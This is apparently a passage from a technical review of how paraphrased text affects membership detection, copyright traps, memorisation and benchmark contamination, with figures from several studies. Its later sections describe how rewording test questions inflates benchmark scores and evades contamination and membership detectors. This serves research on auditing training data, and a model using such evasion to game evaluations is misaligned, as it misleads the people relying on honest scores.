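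As with self-comparison, pooling also magnifies any other consistent difference, in this case between the two models. The p-values for Pythia 410M before it trained on the collections were 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), an extended version of the study, adds five models that could not have trained on one of the collections, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.33. Six of these nine p-values are below 0.05, whereas valid p-values would be that low about one time in twenty. The results are not independent, and none was below the study's cutoff of 10<sup>−4</sup>, but we can't read that cutoff as a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

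Choosing the published version at random would give the test a firmer basis. Suppose an owner writes ten equivalent versions of each of 500 documents and publishes one of each at random. A model that never saw them should rank the published version first in about 50 cases. If a model does so in 80 cases, the probability of a result that high by chance is well under one in 10,000, however the ten versions differ in style. STAMP, an earlier method, uses a related comparison between public and private versions. It missed all four collections at the 10<sup>−4</sup> cutoff in Shetty and colleagues' tests, so tests made valid in this way may be less sensitive.

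SPECTRA also requires the owner to publish altered text. Human readers rated 98% of a sample at least 4 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but gave full marks to fewer than half. In one published example, the original says a rugby player captained a hockey club in its first season, and the altered text adds the claim that the player led it "to success".

The experiments used models trained on the marked paraphrases exactly as published. They show that paraphrasing can create a detectable signal, but not whether the signal would survive if a developer paraphrased the text again before training. The signal depends on token probabilities, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

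### A simulated mark that survives rewording

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes planting rare words, unusual phrases, changes in word order, distinctive claims or code identifiers. The owner later checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the planted material than to matched controls. The study reports an AUC of 0.902 without countermeasures and 0.864 after complete rewording.

These figures come from a simulation. Weinberg did not train a language model, and says the main next step is to test real models. The program drew random scores for untrained models and shifted them upwards for trained ones. Weinberg assumed that 31% of the marks survive complete rewording.

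The formula for the size of the shift adds separate amounts for the frequency of the marks, the size of the model and the type of mark. If we set the frequency to zero, so that no marks remain, the other amounts still add up to 0.038 for a medium-sized model and rare-word marks, enough for an AUC of about 0.75. The simulated signal therefore can't disappear however thoroughly someone rewords the text, so the 0.864 is not evidence that a real signal would survive rewording.

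Weinberg attributes the result to "semantic leakage", meaning that a model can learn a planted claim even after its wording changes. This is plausible because a faithful paraphrase must keep a text's claims. If an owner invents a claim that appears nowhere else, a model that repeats it probably got it from that text. The same inference doesn't work for an ordinary sentence about a well-known event, because the model could have learned its content from many sources. A planted rare word is easier to lose, since a rewriter can replace it with a common one. Fuzzy copyright traps, which repeat a planted passage with small changes, are another way to try to make a signal survive.

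A distinctive claim must be false or at least unfamiliar to work well, and the owner's readers will see it too. A developer could also remove it along with other doubtful statements.

### Membership scores as evidence

Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) relied on documents and company admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behaviour. They argue that membership scores alone would not be reliable enough to replace such evidence when a developer may have reworded the work.

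Their formal standard for reliability is stricter than the test in their experiment. The standard requires a detector to give nearly the same score to an original and its paraphrase on the same model, whereas the experiment kept the query fixed and changed the training data. Loss-based detectors would often fail the standard even on a model trained on neither version, because one wording can be more predictable than the other.

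The experiments show that an auditor can't clear a developer on the basis of a low score, because rewording can hide training that would otherwise have been easy to detect. A high score can still be evidence of training. Its strength depends on how often comparable non-members score as high on the same model, and rewording the training data doesn't by itself raise that rate if the auditor sets a new cutoff for each model.

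Rewording the training text weakens a positive result. On Pile-CC under LoRA, a flag from Ratio at a 1% false-positive rate was 18.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member when the model trained on originals, and 3.4 times as likely when it trained on rewrites. A judge who began with even odds would put the probability of membership at about 95% in the first case and 77% in the second, but would not know which case applied.

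Whether a detector is right also depends on the claim under dispute. After full fine-tuning on rewrites, Ratio flagged most of the originals. That result is correct if the claim is that the developer used the work in some form, but a false positive if the claim is that the developer trained on its exact text. Whether training on a paraphrase infringes copyright is a legal question that can't be settled by measuring detection rates.

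All of these figures come from small models fine-tuned on known data. Models that saw a work only in pre-training are harder to test, even if nobody reworded it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used the public training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia to count the copies of each passage, and found that the loss-based signal was indistinguishable from noise for passages with 1 to 1,000 copies. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) adds that the low false-positive rate needed for proof is difficult to measure when a developer does not disclose the training data. An owner who planted a random mark before publication has an advantage because the unreleased versions can serve as matched controls.

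## What models retain from reworded text, and what they restate in new words

An owner who plants a mark in a text knows what to look for in a model trained on it. Researchers use the same idea to study memorisation directly. They add passages to the training data, control how often each one appears and how much its copies differ, and then measure what the model retained.

### Copyright traps with changed tokens

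A copyright trap is a long, unique sequence that an owner hides in a published text, often where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. A trap may need as many as 1,000 repetitions to work, but developers routinely remove repeated text from training data, commonly by deleting any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested traps whose copies differ slightly. They had Llama 2 7B generate 100 passages of 100 tokens, and planted each passage ten times in a public-domain book, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced by plausible alternatives. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the books. They then used a Ratio detector to try to separate the original passages from 100 similar ones that they had not planted.

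| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original alone | 0.59 |

Adding nine exact copies to the original raised the AUC by 0.31, and adding nine copies with four tokens changed in each raised it by 0.28. Four changes can also be enough to get past the 50-token rule, because if one falls in each quarter of the passage, the longest unchanged run is at most 48 tokens.

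### What one fuzzy duplicate is worth

AUC cannot exceed 1, so each further copy tends to add less to it, and differences in AUC are hard to compare. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, therefore express the effect of a fuzzy duplicate as a fraction of an exact copy. They continued the training of GPT-Neo 1.3B and several other small models on books with planted passages, and calculated the fraction as follows:

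1. Train models on one exact copy of each passage, then two, and so on up to ten, and record the AUC each time.
2. Train a model on the original and nine fuzzy duplicates, and record its AUC.
3. Find the number of exact copies, ν, that would give the same AUC, interpolating between whole numbers.
4. Calculate the worth of one fuzzy duplicate, ρ = (ν − 1) / 9. The subtraction removes the original, and the division shares the remaining effect among the nine duplicates.

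In one run with ten replaced tokens, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. Not counting the original, the nine fuzzy duplicates had the same effect as 5.36 exact copies, so each was equivalent to 5.36/9, or about 0.60, of an exact copy. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Worth of one fuzzy duplicate (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
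| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

The paper's main result of 0.8 corresponds to about five replaced tokens. With ten replaced, two fuzzy duplicates together contribute more to memorisation than one exact copy. Results were similar for the other models and with two other detectors.

The model could also connect pieces of a passage across interruptions. When Shilov and colleagues cut the passage into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, each copy was still worth 0.83 of an exact copy. With ten random tokens in each gap, it was worth 0.70. The same pieces scattered separately through the training data were worth only 0.48, so the model had learned something about how they fit together. Shuffling pieces of the passage did more damage than inserting tokens, and a copy was worth only about 0.53 when 10% of all token pairs were in the wrong order.

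These gains in memorisation rarely led to reproduction. Given the first half of a passage, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced continuations with an average BLEU score of 0.18 after training on ten exact copies, 0.11 when nine of the ten had ten tokens replaced, and 0.06 after training on the original alone. Even with ten exact copies, it reproduced only 4 of the 100 passages word for word.

Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They searched 5% of the collection and estimated from this that a passage had, on average, about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Passages repeated 1,000 times are not typical, but SlimPajama contains over 700,000 that occur at least that often.

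One source of fuzzy duplicates is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a template and differ only in the name and a few details. The articles state different facts but reinforce one another's wording. If the training data left out one such article, a membership detector that flagged it as a member would be wrong, even though the model would have memorised much of its wording.

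### Shared tokens or shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mostly "syntactic" rather than "semantic". By "syntactic" they mean that it depends on shared tokens, not on grammar in particular. Two experiments support this conclusion.

One experiment compared plausible replacements with random ones. RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text, filled each gap with either one of its ten most likely candidates or a random token from its vocabulary. With ten tokens replaced, copies were worth 0.65 if the replacements were plausible and 0.54 if they were random. Increasing the number of plausible replacements from ten to 15 had a larger effect than switching from plausible to random ones, lowering the value to 0.52.

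But a plausible token can change the meaning. "Reopened" and "May" fit the lighthouse sentence as well as "closed" and "March" do, but they reverse what it reports. The comparison is therefore more a test of whether fluent text helps memorisation than of whether shared meaning does.

In the other experiment, three language models each wrote nine paraphrases of every passage, with instructions to keep the meaning. The table compares these paraphrases with copies in which random tokens replace some of the original tokens.

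| The nine other copies | Worth of each (ρ) | Single tokens shared with the original | Four-token runs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 33 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 42 |
| 15 random replacements | 0.43 | 93 | 53 |

A copy with 15 random tokens makes little sense, but it increased memorisation of the original more than any paraphrase did. Paraphrases that overlapped more with the original also increased memorisation more. Shilov and colleagues infer that most of the paraphrases' effect comes from the tokens they share with the original, though they don't rule out some effect of meaning.

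Overlap does not explain everything in the table. GPT-4o's paraphrases were worth as much as copies with 20 random replacements, although the paraphrases shared only 29 four-token runs with the original and the copies shared 42. Shared meaning or fluency could explain this, since fluency was worth 0.11 in the comparison of plausible and random tokens. GPT-4o's paraphrases also varied widely in how closely they followed the original. Worth rises faster at high overlap, so a few near-copies could raise the average.

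The test is also much better at finding retained wording than retained content, because the detector scores the model's loss on the original tokens. A model might learn a passage's full content from nine paraphrases and still assign a low probability to the original wording. The study could not check whether this happened, because the passages were machine-generated text with no facts to ask about. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models trained from scratch may retain more meaning than the small ones they tested.

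### Planted biographies and test questions

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, tested the retention of facts as well as wording. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, some on 100 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data, after removing documents that already contained them. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts that appeared zero times make good non-members because they differ from the members only by chance.

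Wei and colleagues tested whether models remember exact wording. They took pairs of sentences from the paraphrase collections MRPC and PAWS, inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training data, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The models began to prefer the inserted sentence after as few as four repetitions. Meaning cannot explain this preference, because both sentences in a pair mean the same thing. The random choice also makes it unlikely that the inserted sentences were easier to predict from the start. DE-COP lacks this safeguard because its original passages and their paraphrases have different authors.

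For another pair of models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 mini reworded the MMLU questions and the biographies. A biography due to appear 64 times was written in 64 different versions. Each biography describes an invented person, such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, and includes a university, a date of birth, an email address and a long random identifier. A program rejected any version that left out one of these details.

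Wei and colleagues then tried to recover the details in several ways. In the easiest test, the model saw the whole original biography except for one detail, which it had to pick from ten candidates, or 15 for email addresses. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies reached 100%, and the one trained on paraphrases reached 89%. Guessing would score 10% or less.

A harder test gave the models only the person's name. Of the two larger models, the one trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many repetitions. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that varied wording builds a stronger memory for content. The advantage depended on model size and question type. The smaller model trained on paraphrases could not write the details without a list of candidates.

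By contrast, models of both sizes trained on paraphrased MMLU questions scored no better than guessing on the originals. This is weak evidence that they retained nothing, because models of this kind score close to chance on MMLU anyway. In a separate evaluation, Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens scored 24.9% and 28.0%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can't use the multiple-choice format may be unable to show what it has learned from a question.

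Another result from the same study supports this explanation. Some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, appeared in the training data in multiple-choice form. When Wei and colleagues presented them as sentences with a gap to fill, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose. The models failed to transfer what they had memorised to a new format, so the failure on MMLU may have little to do with paraphrasing. Fine-tuning on reworded test questions differs because it concentrates training on a much smaller set of texts.

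### Why a fact can outlast its wording

Rewording a biography changes its sentences but keeps its facts. If a model trains on 64 versions of Dora Sloan's biography, most of the sentences appear once or a few times, but her name appears with her university in all 64. Training therefore strengthens the link between her name and the university more than the model's memory of any one sentence.

Exact copies make the university easier to predict because the same words always come before it. The model can continue the familiar sequence without relying on the name, so it should recall the university well when the prompt repeats that sequence and badly when it doesn't.

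The results for exact copies largely fit this account. When the prompt gave only the name, or the name and nationality, the models did worse on most details that came later in the biography, where the prompt differed most from the training text. They could write out a person's random identifier when given the full preceding text, but produced a generic statement when given only the name. Email addresses were an exception because the models recovered them well from every kind of prompt. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, makes the related point that a model which has memorised a sentence has also memorised the fact it states, but only in a "low-level representation".

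The account also reduces the apparent conflict with mosaic memory. In both studies, the models retained what the copies had in common. Shilov and colleagues scored every token of the original passage, including the many that the paraphrases had replaced. Wei and colleagues scored only the personal details, which the paraphrases had kept word for word. MMLU also fits the account, because each correct answer is one of four letters. The letter B is the answer to about a quarter of all questions, so it gives the model little to link to any particular question.

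The biographies therefore don't establish memory for meaning in a strict sense. "Phoenix, Arizona" is itself a string, and the model may have linked it to another string. Neither study ran a stricter test, which would also reword the facts in the training data, for example by writing "the capital of Arizona", and then ask for the city's name.

Hubble's closest equivalent to a paraphrase test uses chat logs. Each log came from a person playing a character with a short written description, and only the log went into the training data. In one log, the user calls dancing "my ticket to fame", and the description says that the person is an amazing dancer. Given a username, the models chose the right description from ten about as often as chance. Given a description, they picked the right username up to 34% of the time when the log had appeared 64 times in the training data. So some information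 survived a change of wording, although descriptions and logs can share telling words. For example, the dancer's log and description both mention a dislike of country music.

Changing the wording of a request may matter less than changing the wording of the training text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for six epochs on data containing three copies each of 100 invented customer records. They asked for the records in the training format, in a paraphrase of it and in other ways. The requests that drew out full records recovered 77% to 79% of them, regardless of wording. When the data contained only one copy of each record, the model never produced a complete record.

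### Outputs that restate training text

People in privacy and copyright disputes care about what a model writes as well as what it has retained. Ippolito and colleagues noted that plagiarism researchers had long looked for more than exact matches, and suggested adapting plagiarism-detection tools. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Zeng and colleagues used such a tool to compare a model's output with its fine-tuning data and sort the matches into three types. The invented outputs below illustrate each type, using the earlier passage about the council and the lighthouse.

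| Type | Example of an output |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | The council voted to save the tower, and it will publish its reasons next week. |
| Paraphrase memorisation | Councillors chose to keep the building and will explain their decision in a week's time. |
| Idea memorisation | The lighthouse will stay. |

Idea memorisation covers outputs that condense a training passage into fewer sentences or expand it into more. It matters for privacy because a one-line summary of a medical record can disclose as much as the record.

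The tool finds matches by comparing word counts, giving rare words more weight, so it is likely to miss thorough paraphrases. The lighthouse paraphrase from earlier shares "the", "in", "its" and "March" with its original, and only "March" is at all distinctive. The tool can also flag text that the model did not take from the matching passage, since an accurate summary of a well-known event will resemble many documents. As with verbatim matches, unseen documents would provide a baseline.

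CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether models copy fiction literally, by reproducing a book's text, or non-literally, by reusing its events or characters in a new story. Wei and colleagues explain that this distinction matters in law because copyright generally doesn't protect facts, but it protects more of a work than its literal text. Non-literal copying shows that a model has retained a story, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on the book, because a famous plot also appears in reviews, summaries and study guides.

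### When suppression removes only the exact copies

Researchers usually count exact copies to measure how well a method stops a model from reproducing its training text. Zhang, Shang and Li also checked for similar text. Their method changes the model's internal activity rather than its weights. A probe monitors that activity for signs of recall while the model generates text, and the method changes it when the signal is strong enough. A strength setting controls the size of the change.

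One study tested Pythia 2.8B on passages from its training data and compared each output with the true continuation. It counted exact copies, and also inexact outputs whose embedding similarity to the true continuation was above 0.8. The last column of the table adds the two.

| Strength | Exact copies | Similar but not exact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
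| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| 15 | 8.1% | 21.8% | 29.9% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

At the weakest setting, exact copies fell by more than half while similar outputs rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The simplest explanation for the rise is that some outputs stopped being exact without changing very much. The totals give little support to the idea that the model had started to paraphrase what it could no longer copy. The share of all outputs with a similarity above 0.8 (last column), which includes exact copies because their similarity is 1, fell by about 24 percentage points.

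The middle column is also weak evidence of paraphrasing, because an output that differs from the original by a single comma is counted there. Many such outputs would still count as memorised under the 0.75 BLEU rule. At the weakest setting, an average of 54.5% of the four-token runs in the outputs still matched the true continuation, so much of the original wording remained.

Zhang and colleagues note that the measure can't distinguish leaked training information from legitimate similarity, and they don't claim that their method prevents idea memorisation. Running the same test on comparable passages that the model had not seen would show how much of the 19.8% at the strongest setting comes from a shared topic alone.

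The customer records avoid this difficulty, because nobody could guess an invented email address from the topic. With three copies of each record, strong suppression cut the recovery of full records from 77% to 1%, but the model's accuracy on maths problems also fell, from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the same setting cut recovery only from 100% to 84%, and the model still produced every email address. A test for complete records alone would have counted 16 of those 100 people as protected.

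## Reworded test questions in training data and their effect on scores

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the training data contained the test questions. Developers therefore search their data for the questions, usually by looking for long runs of shared text, and delete the matches. Rewording a question breaks up those runs, so the search can miss a reworded copy. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much such copies raise scores.

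### Rules based on shared runs of text

GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 tokens as contamination, and GPT-4's developers used 50 characters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the procedures disclosed for nine models. The reported runs range from 10 to 20 tokens. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mention a check on meaning, and they don't describe it.

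These rules take little compute and catch exact copies, but, like the ten-token filter described earlier, they miss copies with small changes scattered through them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" in the original but "produce 16 eggs each day" in the reworded version, and the rest of the problem changes in the same way. The two versions never share more than four words in a row.

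The rules can also match questions that are different. Two MMLU questions on group theory concern different theorems, but both have the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", and these shared options can be enough for a match.

### A small model with GPT-4's scores

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword test questions and try again whenever a rewrite failed an overlap check. They then trained small models on the reworded questions, with 16 passes over those from MMLU, and tested the models on the original questions.

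| Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores were close to GPT-4's at the time, and well above its 67.0% on HumanEval. Llama 2 13B also reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on the test questions and options translated into Chinese.

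This was an extreme case, because the training set consisted of reworded versions of all the test questions. The scores therefore can't show whether the models had learned particular answers or become better at that type of question.

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage search for reworded questions. An embedding model first retrieves the training texts most similar to each test question, and GPT-4 then judges whether any of them is the same question. On reworded and translated MMLU questions, this search had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99. A 10-gram rule scored zero, almost inevitably, because the rewriting process rejected anything an overlap check could catch. The non-matching pairs were random, which made GPT-4's task easier than in a real search, where every candidate resembles the test question.

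In a sample of the Stack, a large collection of public code, the search found reworded versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. It found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model. Developers who train on another model's text can therefore end up with test questions in their training data without copying them from anywhere.

### Detectors that see only the model

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they have to rely on its behaviour. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary instructions mixed with half of the questions from four benchmarks. Having GPT-4 reword the questions reduced the benefit of training on them but didn't remove it. When the reworded questions appeared five times, average accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on the half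 used in training and by 7 on the other half.

Seven membership detectors were then run on Llama 3.1 8B at a 5% false-positive rate. They detected 14% to 40% of the questions when the model had been trained on five copies of the originals, but 4% to 7.5%, about the same as guessing, when it had been trained on the reworded versions.

Rewording the questions at test time didn't reveal that the model had trained on versions of them either. The model trained on reworded questions scored 64.0% on the originals and 63.5% on a new rewording, so a similar score on reworded questions doesn't rule out contamination.

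Changing the content of the questions may work better. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained two vision-language models on reworded benchmark questions, and their scores on the originals also rose. The study reports that a detector that compares scores on the originals with scores on versions whose meaning was changed still classified these models as contaminated.

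### A definition based on what an item teaches

Spiesberger and colleagues count more than reworded questions as duplicates. They define a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination.

A training task counts as a duplicate of a test problem if anyone who can solve the training task can also solve the test problem, even if the reverse isn't true. For example, a problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, asks for a function that reports whether two lists have an element in common. A training task that asks for a list of all the common elements counts as a duplicate, because anyone who can produce that list can also see whether it is empty. A training task whose solution covers only part of a test problem doesn't count.

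Two tasks can also count as duplicates if they look unrelated but need the same algorithm. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second.

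### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, which makes a direct search possible. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total, as follows:

1. Convert each text and test item into an embedding, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. For each test item, take 100 candidates from each of five data sets, choosing either the most similar texts or a random sample from the top 0.1%.
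3. Have Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each candidate is a duplicate.
4. Have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check the accepted pairs, asking whether the training text supplies the algorithm that the test item needs.

Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

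Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the errors of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training task was the more general of the two, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category. The researchers describe their totals as lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted and because they did not search most of the pre-training data.

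That argument is safer for MBPP than for CodeForces. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly marked 1.4% of them as duplicates would find at least one false duplicate for about 76% of problems, even if no real ones existed. Gemini 3 Pro's check should remove many such errors, but the error rates are for the first judge. The hand-labelled sample contained only 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, and that judge marked none of them as duplicates. For MBPP, the most similar text alone was a duplicate for about 90% of problems, which a false-positive rate near 5% can't explain.

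A minority of the duplicates were paraphrases of test questions. Among 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, 15.3% were almost word-for-word copies, 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language, and 63.2% were different problems with the same algorithm. The corresponding figures for a sample of MBPP pairs were 2.2%, 19.3% and 42.9%.

The definition therefore greatly affects the reported numbers. MBPP includes tasks such as calculating the volume of a sphere and picking the even numbers out of a list. Any large collection of code will contain these tasks, and a student who learned them from a textbook would not be cheating. But their presence means that an MBPP score can't measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

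### What the standard filters removed

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
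| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

A rule that compares text can't be expected to match two different problems that share an algorithm, so much of this failure follows from the definition. The Olmo team had also already filtered its data, which may have removed some of the easiest cases. But filters can also miss exact copies if nobody applies them to the right data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores, appeared word for word in the data for the model's last training stage. The team has since corrected this.

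### Soft matching

Some search methods fall between exact matching and search by meaning because they tolerate small changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search engine that represents each word as a vector and finds phrases that match a query even if some words differ, are missing or are extra. The engine usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens of web text in less than 0.3 seconds.

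To check a test question, the program divides it into all its overlapping 10-token sequences and looks for each in the training text. It flags the question if at least 80% of the sequences have a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. On 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338, and soft matching added 36. The researchers read the additional 36 and judged 29 to be real:

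- 18 were near-copies. A question about direct and alternating current, for instance, had lost the word "in".
- 11 were the same problem with different numbers. One test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11. The training text has 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution.

Yang and colleagues had found similar number swaps in GSM8K and left open whether they count as contamination. Under the functional definition they usually would, because the solution method is the same.

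Soft matching found 29 questions that exact matching missed, a modest increase of about 9%. It compares texts word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" or recognise two differently worded descriptions of the same algorithm. It can also match phrases that differ in meaning. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62, enough to count as a match. The rates for Olmo 3 are much higher, but they don't show that soft matching missed most of the duplicates in the corpus it searched, because the two studies searched different text for different benchmarks and used different definitions.

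### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half to test whether duplicates raise scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model.

The clearest results came from MuSR, whose murder mysteries each have two suspects. Every story is based on a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so a program can reword it thoroughly by writing a new story from the same tree. The program can also change the facts about the innocent suspect without changing the answer.

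The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, compared with the model before fine-tuning. The last column shows the change on a related benchmark that served as a control.

| Benchmark and training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new story from the same tree | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR, innocent suspect's facts changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
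| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The effect depends on the benchmark. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on puzzles that were paraphrased, given new categories and had their clues reordered lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The ZebraLogic results are also harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles. On MBPP, the gain of 7.2 points on unseen problems is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

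### Why the gains on unseen questions are not memorisation

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that did not appear in the fine-tuning data in any form. When it improves on such a question, it must have learned something that applies across the benchmark, such as the format, the kind of reasoning required, or patterns in how the program generated the questions. In MuSR, for example, it could learn to check both suspects for means, motive and opportunity.

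Comparing the two halves gives a rough estimate of how much of a gain is specific to the questions seen in training. With exact copies of MBPP problems, the gain was 14.2 points larger on the seen half, so the model had probably memorised many of the solutions. With semantic duplicates, the difference was only 1.5 points. On MuSR, there was almost no difference, even with exact copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to other questions in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains stop there is weak. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can hardly do a test may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions. HumanEval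 was a closer match for MBPP, and the score on it rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates, which suggests that the model learned something more widely useful. The duplicates were new solutions with a comment above each line of code, so they may have been better teaching material than the originals.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were closest to the benchmark questions but weren't duplicates. Scores on MuSR and MBPP hardly changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. The researchers conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than similarity of topic.

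However, the training set contained no duplicates of questions in the unseen half, only other questions of the same type, so the gain on those questions can't come from duplicates of them. The "similar" texts for MuSR also weren't very similar. Their highest cosine similarity was about 0.4, and a manual review found no puzzles like MuSR's among them. A better comparison would be to train the model on newly generated MuSR mysteries that match no test item, with worked solutions by the same teacher. If those also raised the score by 20 points, the cause would be practice on that type of question.

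After three passes through exact copies of the MuSR questions, Olmo 3 scored 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the solutions and 82.5% when GPT-4.1 mini had written them. This difference fits the idea that Olmo 3 was learning a method from the solutions.

### A natural rate, borrowed from another benchmark

A training set made up of test duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, which works out to about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training texts.

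They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions. They then trained three models for ten passes and compared them with models trained on ordinary examples alone or on exact copies. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
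|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points, and all three differences were statistically significant. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models answered nearly every seen question correctly, but only 66% and 75% of the unseen ones. Memorisation of particular questions explains that gap, but not the smaller gains on the unseen half.

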